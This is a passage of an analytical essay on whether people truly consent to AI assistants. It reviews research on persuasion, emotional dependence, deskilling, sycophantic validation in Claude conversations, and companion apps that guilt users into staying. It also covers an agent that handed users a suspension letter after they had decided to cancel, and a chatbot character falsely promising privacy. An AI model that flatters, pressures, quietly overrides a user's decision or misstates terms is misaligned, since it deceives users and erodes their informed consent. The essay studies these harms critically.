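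Before disclosure, between 30% and 39% of people in each group kept their book. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, disclosure cut this by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in eight of those who had kept the book changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues take the fact that most stood by their choice as a sign of real conviction. It may be, but people who resented the steering couldn't swap their book for a different one. They could only trade it for a dollar, though the books cost $7.40 on average in the shop. Most people had also preferred the dollar from the start, so the result describes only the minority who liked their book enough to keep it.

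A proper test would have four stages: influence, agreement, full disclosure and a free chance to withdraw. The agreement must give permission for something, which rating fitness trackers does not. Permission to train on private conversations would be suitable, because a company wrongs people if it uses their conversations without asking, and it can still delete them if someone withdraws before training begins. Participants would first use an assistant for a few weeks and write down the terms they would accept. The assistant would then make the same request to everyone and offer the same payment. It would present the request neutrally to one group and argue for it openly and accurately to a second. With a third group it would have a hidden aim and play down the drawbacks, and with a fourth it would appeal to the user's loyalty.

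After people had agreed or refused, the researchers would show half of each group what the assistant's instructions were, which of its remarks served them and what it had left out. The other half would read an equally long notice about something irrelevant, since some people change their minds simply because they are asked again. Then everyone would choose again, without the assistant and with no answer preselected. Those who withdrew should be left as if they had refused at the start, with the payment returned, their conversations deleted and the service unchanged.

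Invented figures for two of the groups show how to read the result.

| Share of everyone in the group | Agree at first | Agree after the irrelevant notice | Agree after full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| Hidden aim | 60% | 57% | 44% |

The hidden aim raises agreement by 20 percentage points at first. The difference is still 19 points after the irrelevant notice but falls to 6 after full disclosure, so about two thirds of the extra agreement depended on people not knowing about the aim. The percentages have to cover everyone in each group, including those who refused. Otherwise, researchers would be comparing keen volunteers in the neutral group with a mixture of keen and reluctant ones in the other.

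Withdrawal would be good evidence that something was wrong with the original agreement, but people might also withdraw from a deal that suited them because they were angry about how they were treated. The researchers could separate the two by offering the same terms on behalf of a different company. Someone who accepts was objecting to the treatment rather than the deal.

Staying would prove less, because a person whose preferences the assistant had thoroughly reshaped would stay too, and the writing experiments suggest that some influences outlast disclosure because they have changed what comes to mind. The terms people wrote down at the beginning would show who had ended up accepting something they once ruled out. Researchers could then read those people's conversations to see whether they had met a good argument or only a one-sided one. It would also be worth delaying the training for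 a few months and asking everyone again before it began, because much of the AI's effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants.

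## Experiments on dependence and on doing without AI

The effects of persuasion can fade within months, but dependence should grow with use. In version two of the story, the woman found it hard to stop using her assistant after a year. She might have come to want it more or become worse at managing without it. Either can happen without the other. For example, someone can forget how to write a report but feel no attachment to the software that writes it. Most experiments on how much people want AI last a few weeks, and many on how well they manage without it take less than an hour.

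### Wanting without liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. The two normally go together, but a gambler may enjoy slot machines less each month and still want to play them more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same split in people who talk to relationship-seeking AI. Such a model behaves like a friend by joking, simulating emotion, confiding in the user and showing a personal interest.

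The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly gave each person one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from very cold to very warm. They set the warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to the model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtract to make it colder as it processes text. Users can't easily undo the effect by asking the model to act differently. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later.

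In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the warm versions lost some appeal and partly because participants grew to like the cold ones. Participants didn't find the warm versions any more helpful.

Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, a measure called separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week overall, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. By the end of the month, people who'd had a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and conversations on emotional topics added 7.5 points. A single session had no clear effect on this inclination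 a month later, however friendly the model was.

Friendships between people also lose their novelty while attachment deepens, but friends usually come to understand each other better. These participants felt less understood over the weeks, especially with the warmer versions.

Kirk and colleagues also worked out a trend for each person. Liking for the AI and sadness at stopping both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more without becoming sadder to stop. The remaining 23.0% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming.

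That figure covers all five versions, including the cold ones, and counts any trend in the right direction, however small, so it isn't the share of people harmed by friendly chatbots. The randomised comparison is more useful. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern, a measure medical researchers call the number needed to harm. That is roughly 25% of people with a warm version and 21% with a cold one. When Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed emotions with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a cold one, the number fell to 11, or roughly 27% against 18%. So a chatbot's personality can produce wanting without liking, but most people don't react that way, and many of those who do would probably have done so with a cold model.

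Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, and people can be sad to lose something without craving it. Some may have been sorry that a study paying £12 an hour was ending, though this can't explain why the warm versions made people sadder than the cold ones.

To check the questionnaires against behaviour, the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them either leave at once or spend some unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI. 44% said goodbye, and the rate was highest for a moderately warm version. But the warm versions together didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because many users of the coldest version said goodbye too. People who had talked to the AI for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as those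 who'd had one session. These two groups weren't randomly assigned, so the comparison can't show that a month of use caused the difference. The same limit applies to the finding that people were keener on future companionship after a month than after one session.

Four weeks with a warm model had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. Participants felt slightly better straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, but no worse than people who'd had only one session. This suggests that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a harm, though the comparison with the one-session group wasn't randomised.

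Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the warmest model put people off. Commercial models seem to be near that moderate level. Kirk and colleagues had another AI score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model fell between the unsteered version and the moderately warm one, and models were getting friendlier every year.

### What other trials of companionship found

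Researchers at MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had already run a trial of the same length with less striking results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people through more than 300,000 messages. They varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and whether the conversations were personal. Neither significantly affected the outcomes, which included loneliness and emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but unhappy people may have used it more.

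Both trials found that a month of conversation does little for people's wellbeing. Their results differ more on the effect of conversation topic. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations made people rely on the AI more, but the MIT and OpenAI trial had half as many participants and may have missed an effect of that size. It also varied the model's personality less finely, so it isn't strong evidence that personality doesn't matter.

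Neither trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) made that comparison with 12,365 French adults in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*. They asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The people who talked to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that they also spent less time with friends and family, although they found the conversations pleasant. The sample was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But participants knew which group they were in, and talking about their lives as a daily assignment may be gloomier than chatting when they feel like it.

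If the French result holds for voluntary use, it matters more for consent than the sadness in the British trial, because losing touch with friends makes an AI harder to give up.

Some smaller trials suggest that chatbots are neither very harmful nor very hard to stop using. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 183 participants either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days, found that the companion had no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new students at the University of British Columbia,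 in which only texting with another student eased loneliness. Using a supportive chatbot helped no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

Some results are positive. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a caring chatbot every day for a week made people less lonely. The relief was temporary, though, and the early appeal that Kirk and colleagues measured could explain some of it, since a week is so short.

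Evidence on longer use is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for about a year. People who kept using it for companionship tended to end up with lower wellbeing, apparently because they had less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, but 108 of them had stopped using chatbots altogether, so quitting is possible for many people. 404 Media reports that in another study, of more than 2,000 people over twelve months, heavier chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later use, but both effects were small. Even small effects could reinforce each other over several years, though a year of surveys can't show whether they do.

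### Working alone again

A user can also become less able to manage without an AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans for three short experiments. Some people solved a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others solved the same problems without it. The AI already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so a user could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

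| Final problems, without AI | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group did better than the control group while the AI was available. Without it, they did worse by 0.45 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.20 in the second and 0.42 in the third.

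The first experiment probably overestimated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. More of them stayed in, which lowered the group's later score. In the second experiment, the researchers selected people by a test taken before using the AI, and the gap in scores fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was also no longer significant.

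How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89%. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the more determined ones may have asked for less help, although the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

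Participants got the same pay whether or not their answers were right, so some may have stopped trying once the easy answers disappeared. That would be a loss of patience rather than of skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant help changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort than before. The difference might not matter much to someone deciding whether to cancel a subscription, since either loss gives her about as much reason to keep paying.

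In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did pay for correct answers. Their 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes with or without help, and then alone again. The help was a simulated AI that revealed the correct position of one object per request. Each request reduced the user's points slightly, by 0.1 for some people and 0.18 for others.

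All three groups got better with practice. Between the first and last stages, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, people with expensive AI by 1.66 and people with cheap AI by 1.32. The difference between no AI and cheap AI could easily be due to chance. In the last stage all three groups were equally accurate, but people who'd had cheap AI took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who'd had none. So the people with cheap AI learned somewhat less than they would have by working alone, at least as measured by speed, but they didn't lose a skill they had started with.

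The AI also made it harder to tell how skilled people were. Wu and colleagues used people's performance in the middle stage to predict how they would do in the last one. The prediction was too high by 0.22 objects a minute for people who had asked for help, or about 6% of what they managed alone, and too low by 0.15 for people who hadn't. An employer who bases targets on AI-assisted work would make a similar mistake, as would a worker who uses her AI-assisted reports to judge how well she would do without the software.

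Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. They mention two trials in education that suggest it can last longer. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that secondary school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, though a version that acted more like a tutor did less damage. André Barcaui found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI. Learners may be a special case, because they miss practice they have not yet had, but some experienced doctors have also done worse without AI after getting used to it. Wu and colleagues suggest that designers delay the help, give partial hints or ask for a first attempt. These measures might preserve more skill, but users could easily switch to a product that just gives the answer.

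### Quitting alone and quitting together

Other people's use of a product can also make it harder to give up. The best measurement of this comes from social media rather than AI. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The researchers told the students that they might receive a randomly chosen offer, which would go ahead only if their earlier answers implied that they would accept it, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

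| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they want to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they want if the other participants are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for all participants to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The bottom row shows that the average user would rather nobody on campus had these apps, although the top row alone would suggest that students love them.

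If a campus without TikTok is valued at $0, the average user is at −$24 with the app and would fall another $55, to −$79, by quitting alone. By the same calculation, quitting Instagram alone would leave the average user at −$53. These figures put dollar amounts on the falling outside option described earlier. Staying is the sensible choice for each student, even though the average student would be better off on a campus without the app.

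In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report that among users who wished the app didn't exist, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Most participants who didn't use TikTok would also have paid to remove it from campus. The researchers found no such trap with maps apps, which they included for comparison, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without them.

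The dollar figures are less certain than the general pattern. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Participants also thought the campus-wide shutdown of Instagram was somewhat unlikely to happen. 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app being on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The fear of missing out could also be exaggerated, in which case some students would find quitting alone less bad than they expect.

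AI may resemble maps in some uses and TikTok in others. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form benefits equally whether or not other people use one. But when other job applicants use AI to polish their letters, an unassisted letter looks worse. Companionship might work in a similar way. People in the French trial spent less time with friends and family, who presumably had less company as a result, though the trial didn't measure this. Researchers could test these comparisons by asking AI users the same three questions.

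Bursztyn and colleagues also point out that a company can profit from making life worse for people who don't use its product. They mention that iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which mark out the person without an iPhone. Such tactics affect consent more than a product's popularity alone does. A student who joins TikTok because everyone else has joined is responding to other students' choices, and it would be odd to call her agreement invalid just for that reason. But if the company deliberately made things worse for people who stay away, it would be more like Zimmerman's employer, who offers poor wages while blocking the workers' other options.

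### Consent to carry on

Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that renewal does not prove that every customer values a service, although companies tend to treat it as proof. A person who wants the conversations more and likes them less will probably still renew. Asking about satisfaction might not identify these people. In the British trial, 93.2% of participants said they had enjoyed the study, and they must include most of the 23% whose liking fell while their wanting rose.

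But wanting something more than one enjoys it doesn't invalidate consent. People who keep scrolling through their phones long after it has stopped being fun still owe the phone company for the data. The extra sadness with a warm model was 6 points on a 100-point scale, far too little to make refusing unbearable. None of these trials shows an outside-option collapse. They do weaken the argument that a user like the woman has come to value her assistant by paying attention to its merits, which is how Pettigrew's character Holt came to value parenthood. If she wants the conversations more each week while finding them duller and feeling less understood, something other than their merits is probably making her want them.

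This may not matter much for a monthly subscription that she can cancel. Permission to train on her conversations needs a higher standard. Over the trial's four weeks, people who discussed emotional matters became steadily more comfortable sharing personal things than people who discussed policy, and also relied on the AI more. The worry is that, if the same happens over a year, her conversations will reveal more private information as she finds it harder to leave.

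The experiments on ability raise a different doubt, about whether people who have used AI can still read well enough to give informed consent. The reading results matter more here than the fractions results, because people need some patience and reading skill to work through a firm's new terms but can make a valid contract even if they are slow at fractions. Participants who had used AI for reading questions skipped more and understood less when they had to read alone. The passages came from practice tests, not contracts, so it is only a guess that the effect extends to terms of service. If it does, a user might come to rely on the assistant to explain terms that its maker wants her to accept.

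Defenders of AI can reply that people knowingly accept dependence on useful tools. Drivers get less exercise than people who walk, and someone who always uses satellite navigation may never learn the streets. Nobody thinks this invalidates the contract for the car or the phone. If the woman understood at the start that her own writing would get rusty, and thought the time saved was worth it, then she agreed to the difficulty of going back.

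That seems right for adults who know what they are giving up. It is less convincing for a child who never learns fractions and then can't follow algebra. It also covers only the dependence itself, and the woman may have agreed to that without agreeing to whatever her firm might later charge. The firm can change the terms after she has come to depend on it, whereas a calculator's owner can keep using it without accepting new terms every year.

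The reply also assumes that people can foresee the dependence, which there is reason to doubt. First impressions of a warm chatbot overstate how engaging people will find it a month later, and one session in the British trial had no detectable effect on people's later plans, so a short free trial would give little warning. In the puzzle experiment, the researchers' statistical predictions from AI-assisted results were a poor guide to how well people would do alone, though the participants might have judged their own abilities better. People can also underestimate a chatbot's benefits. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, participants expected less relief from a companion chatbot than they got, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Someone who refuses a chatbot for fear of dependence may therefore also be misjudging its effects.

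Researchers could test how well people predict their dependence on an AI by asking them at the outset how much they will miss it after a month and how well they will work without it, then comparing the answers with what happens. A user could run a rougher test by going without the assistant for a week before each renewal, and the firm could help by pausing the charge and keeping her records. She would find out whether she can still write a report and whether she misses the conversations or is mostly relieved. But she would be quitting alone, like the students who wanted $55 to give up TikTok. Her colleagues would still have their assistants, and her employer would still expect the report in an hour.

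## What conversation records and withdrawn services show

In most trials of dependence, participants used a chatbot because they were asked to. Records of ordinary use cover people who chose the AI themselves and talked to it about their own marriages, illnesses and quarrels. Companies sometimes withdraw or sell a service that people rely on, and its users then find out what losing it is like.

### A million and a half conversations

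Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant on the consumer site Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Anthropic's own researchers led the work. They wanted to know how often an AI might disempower its user, a narrower question than the gradual disempowerment of a whole society. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't true to her own values, or acts against those values.

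In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might describe the forest accurately but pressure her into thinking that economic needs matter more than wildlife. Or she might keep her own view of the facts and of what matters, but ask the AI to draft a public comment because she is short of time, and send one that doesn't express her position.

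A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They rated each of these three risks on a four-level scale starting at "none".

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI lets a mistaken statistic pass | The AI supports a doubtful belief | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts |
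| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks its opinion | The user regularly asks it who is right or wrong | The user hands over moral judgement altogether |
| Actions | The user asks for input on small decisions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 rated and summarised the rest. The researchers then used a computer to group similar summaries and had a model describe each group, using illustrative phrases instead of real quotations.

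More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of the rating human readers gave, and the first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating on anything. But "within one level" is a lenient test when there are only four levels, because a moderate conversation that Opus rated severe would pass.

This matters because severe ratings were rare. Opus rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for distorting reality. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 2,000, an excellent error rate for most tasks, about two thirds of its severe ratings would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

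The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer still, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. At those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 each day with severe potential for distorting reality and about 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

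The averages also hide large differences between topics. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate for software development, which made up about 40% of all use, was below 1%. For the woman who talks to her assistant every day for company, the 8% is the better guide. At that rate, one conversation a day would give about 29 a year with at least moderate potential, although a few people probably have most of these conversations.

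The AI seldom made things up. In the typical case of reality distortion, a user who already suspected a partner's motives or feared being under surveillance asked the AI for confirmation, got it, and built a larger theory on the answer. Most of these conversations escalated. In the cases about value judgements, users asked whether they were in the wrong, and the AI called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user wanted from the relationship. In the cases about action, the AI wrote whole messages for users to send to people they were dating, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait, and users rarely objected.

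Most accounts of manipulation fit these conversations badly, because nobody had given the assistant a hidden aim and the users asked for exactly what they got. Klenk's account fits better, since an assistant that confirms whatever it hears influences users without regard to whether its method reveals reasons to them. Deferring to an AI isn't wrong in itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has the same kind of potential power over every patient, and that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they give up authority. They worry more when this happens without informed consent or safeguards. A user who asks for one difficult message has plainly agreed to some help, but it is much less clear that someone on her hundredth message has ever agreed to let an AI conduct her love life.

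### Approval now, regret later

Users of Claude can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations (about 720) contained signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and 0.018% (about 270) contained signs that users had acted against their own values.

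In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, mostly to lovers, relatives or former partners. They often regretted it at once. The summary conveys what they wrote with phrases such as "It wasn't me", and others felt they should have trusted their intuition. In a second group of about 50, people had taken up conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still believed the theories and had no regrets.

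Users rated conversations in which they had adopted a false belief above average, and those with signs of a distorted action or value judgement well below it. So people do mark an AI down once they see what has gone wrong. But a user who likes a message the AI has scripted usually rates it before sending it, and one who has come to believe in a conspiracy may never see anything wrong.

So approval is poor evidence that people consented to being guided in this way. In one case they approve too early, and in the other they approve from an altered point of view, like the woman in the earlier example who now prefers chatting to reading. However, the records don't link a person's thumbs up to any later regret, so they can't show how often the same person approves and then regrets it.

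Regret also doesn't prove that an agreement was invalid. People regret even letters they wrote entirely by themselves, so it helps to know what they regret. A man who complains that his former girlfriend blocked him may only be unhappy with the result, but if he complains that he ignored his own doubts because the AI sounded so certain, he is describing a flaw in how he decided, which bears on whether the decision was really his.

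The difference matters to developers because they train models partly on what people prefer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, and later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict what people will prefer and help steer training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over, sampled 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick among them. Having more replies to choose from didn't much change how often it picked disempowering ones, so it didn't favour them as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't filter them out either.

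Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but a new model would change behaviour at once, and the rise took months. People also talked more about personal matters, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide.

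The rise may also reflect only a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose people rate 1,000 conversations, 950 because the AI did a task well or badly and 50 because of a troubling personal exchange. The troubling share is then 5%. If better models halve the 950 to 475, because users no longer bother to report errors, the troubling share rises to 9.5% even though nobody has had a worse conversation. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

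Records like these are good evidence that something happens and of roughly how often it happens with one company's models. They probably undercount harm, since a person who regrets sending an AI-drafted message may never come back to say so. They also don't show what would have happened otherwise. Without the AI, a user's best friend might still have called the partner toxic, or the user might have sent a worse message.

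### Trying to leave

Ending a conversation is the simplest way to refuse an AI. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The apps answered 37% of them with emotional pressure. A companion might complain that the user was leaving too soon, mention a selfie the user hadn't seen yet, or describe itself grabbing the user's arm. One of the six apps never did this, so a company can evidently build a companion that doesn't pressure users to stay.

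In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the same tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low base, because people write very little after an ordinary farewell. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app, so a firm that measured only the length of conversations might mistake irritated customers for devoted ones.

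Faden, Beauchamp and King described this pressure in their example of the physician who makes refusal awkward. A user who stays another five minutes isn't giving anyone permission for anything, so no consent is at stake. Consent would be at stake if the companion behaved the same way when a user tried to cancel a subscription or delete an account.

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected 118 public reports from users about how AI systems handled their history or their changes of mind. Some users said companions had begged them not to delete them or appealed to shared experiences. Others said role-playing systems had written the user's own character as staying or consenting after the user had decided the opposite. Yang found the reports by searching thousands of posts for such complaints, so unlike the 37% in the goodbye study, they can't be used to estimate how common the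 behaviour is.

Yang also ran an experiment in which 360 participants dealt with an assistant that had inferred what they would ordinarily want. When it openly resisted their instruction, fewer completed the task, but the letters they sent matched what they had asked for. In another version, it raised no objection but gave them a letter that suspended an arrangement instead of cancelling it. In that version, 75.0% sent the letter, including 11 people who still gave cancellation as their final intention.

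A suspension might suit someone who is undecided, but those 11 people had decided to leave. They signed for a suspension instead because the finished letter was in front of them. When they met open resistance, people could at least tell that they were in an argument. This suggests that an agent acting on a user's behalf could have a record of completed tasks that looks excellent, even when it hasn't carried out what the user decided.

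### Experienced doctors without their AI

A tool can also be unavailable for a day without anyone cancelling it. Budzyń and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

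| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth. The drop is hard to explain by chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. It suggests that even people with long experience can lose an ability within months, perhaps because they search less hard when they expect the software to flag growths. Unlike the participants in the fractions experiments, these doctors were doing their real jobs, and a missed growth could lead to a patient's death.

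The study had no group of doctors who continued without AI over the same period, so other changes could explain part of the fall. The centres did 1,382 examinations afterwards, compared with 795 before, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Software of this kind usually raises detection, but the last row of the table shows that doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had previously found alone. Something besides lost skill, such as the workload or a different mix of patients, therefore probably lowered detection. Researchers could check this by introducing AI at some centres a year later than at others and testing all the doctors without it.

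If even half of the fall is a loss of skill, the hospitals now have a worse alternative to renewing the software. Without it, they would find fewer adenomas than before they bought it, at least until the doctors had practised again. A patient who agrees to an examination without AI because of the doctor's long record may be relying on a record that is out of date.

### Models that went away

When a company withdraws a service, it creates something like a natural experiment, in which an event outside researchers' control changes people's circumstances. In an early case, in February 2023, Luka stopped the companions in its app Replika from taking part in erotic role-play. Many users wrote that their partner had turned cold or become a stranger, and in March Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. Users had kept their accounts and their companion's name and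 face throughout, but had lost the behaviour they were attached to.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some people had built their working habits around the old model, and others regarded it as a friend or partner. After an outcry, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and did so on 13 February. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

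That 0.1% could well be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. It also counts only people who paid for a subscription and picked the model from a menu, so it leaves out anyone who missed the model but couldn't afford to subscribe. Choosing a model every day doesn't prove dependence on it, though, and some of those people probably just preferred how it wrote.

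Users could export their conversations and instruct a newer model to imitate the old one, but they couldn't keep the old model because OpenAI had never released its weights. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of Claude users with strong attachments who had prepared for this kind of loss by keeping "memory files" of names, anniversaries and shared history, so that a companion could survive from one conversation to the next. Such a file can record what the two did together, but the tone and humour of the replies come largely from the model. A right to export one's history would therefore help people switch tools more than it would help them replace a companion.

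The outcry shows that losing a model can hurt people, which fits the separation distress that Kirk and colleagues measured in their trial. It doesn't show how many were hurt or for how long, since the people who minded most were the most likely to post. The withdrawal is also a poor natural experiment, because everyone lost the model at the same time in August, which left no comparison group, and the subscribers who got it back already differed from the free users who didn't.

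During the brief absence, the returning subscribers tried the replacement, which gave them a comparison that long-term users usually lack. Their choice to go back was therefore somewhat better informed than a routine renewal. But a few angry days are a poor sample of life without the old model. Some subscribers might have felt relieved after a month, and others might have paid twice the price to keep it. Someone would have had to ask them before the retirement and again well afterwards to find out.

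OpenAI didn't need anyone's consent to retire a model, and keeping it might not have been kinder to the people most attached to it. But subscribers' consent is limited, because although they can accept or refuse new terms each month, OpenAI can give 15 days' notice and replace the model they are paying for. A subscriber who preferred the old model can then only choose between accepting the new one and cancelling.

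### Who gets the conversations

Users of Character.AI face a different problem. Their service will probably survive, but their conversations are due to get a new owner. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day with its characters, according to a US Department of Justice filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

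The users had received conflicting assurances about privacy. According to the filing, when people asked a character whether their conversations were private, it might reply, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." But the privacy policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if the company was bought. The company had updated that policy on 1 July, when it was already trying to sell its assets. It had also written in the policy that it did not "sell personal information for monetary consideration", a line that state attorneys general later used against it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

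The character's reply matters for consent even if, as a lawyer might argue, a character in a role-playing app can't make promises for the company. A user who asked that question was trying to understand what she had agreed to, and the company's own product gave her a false answer. By Dougherty's principle, the company can't rely on her acceptance of the policy, at least if she kept confiding because of that answer.

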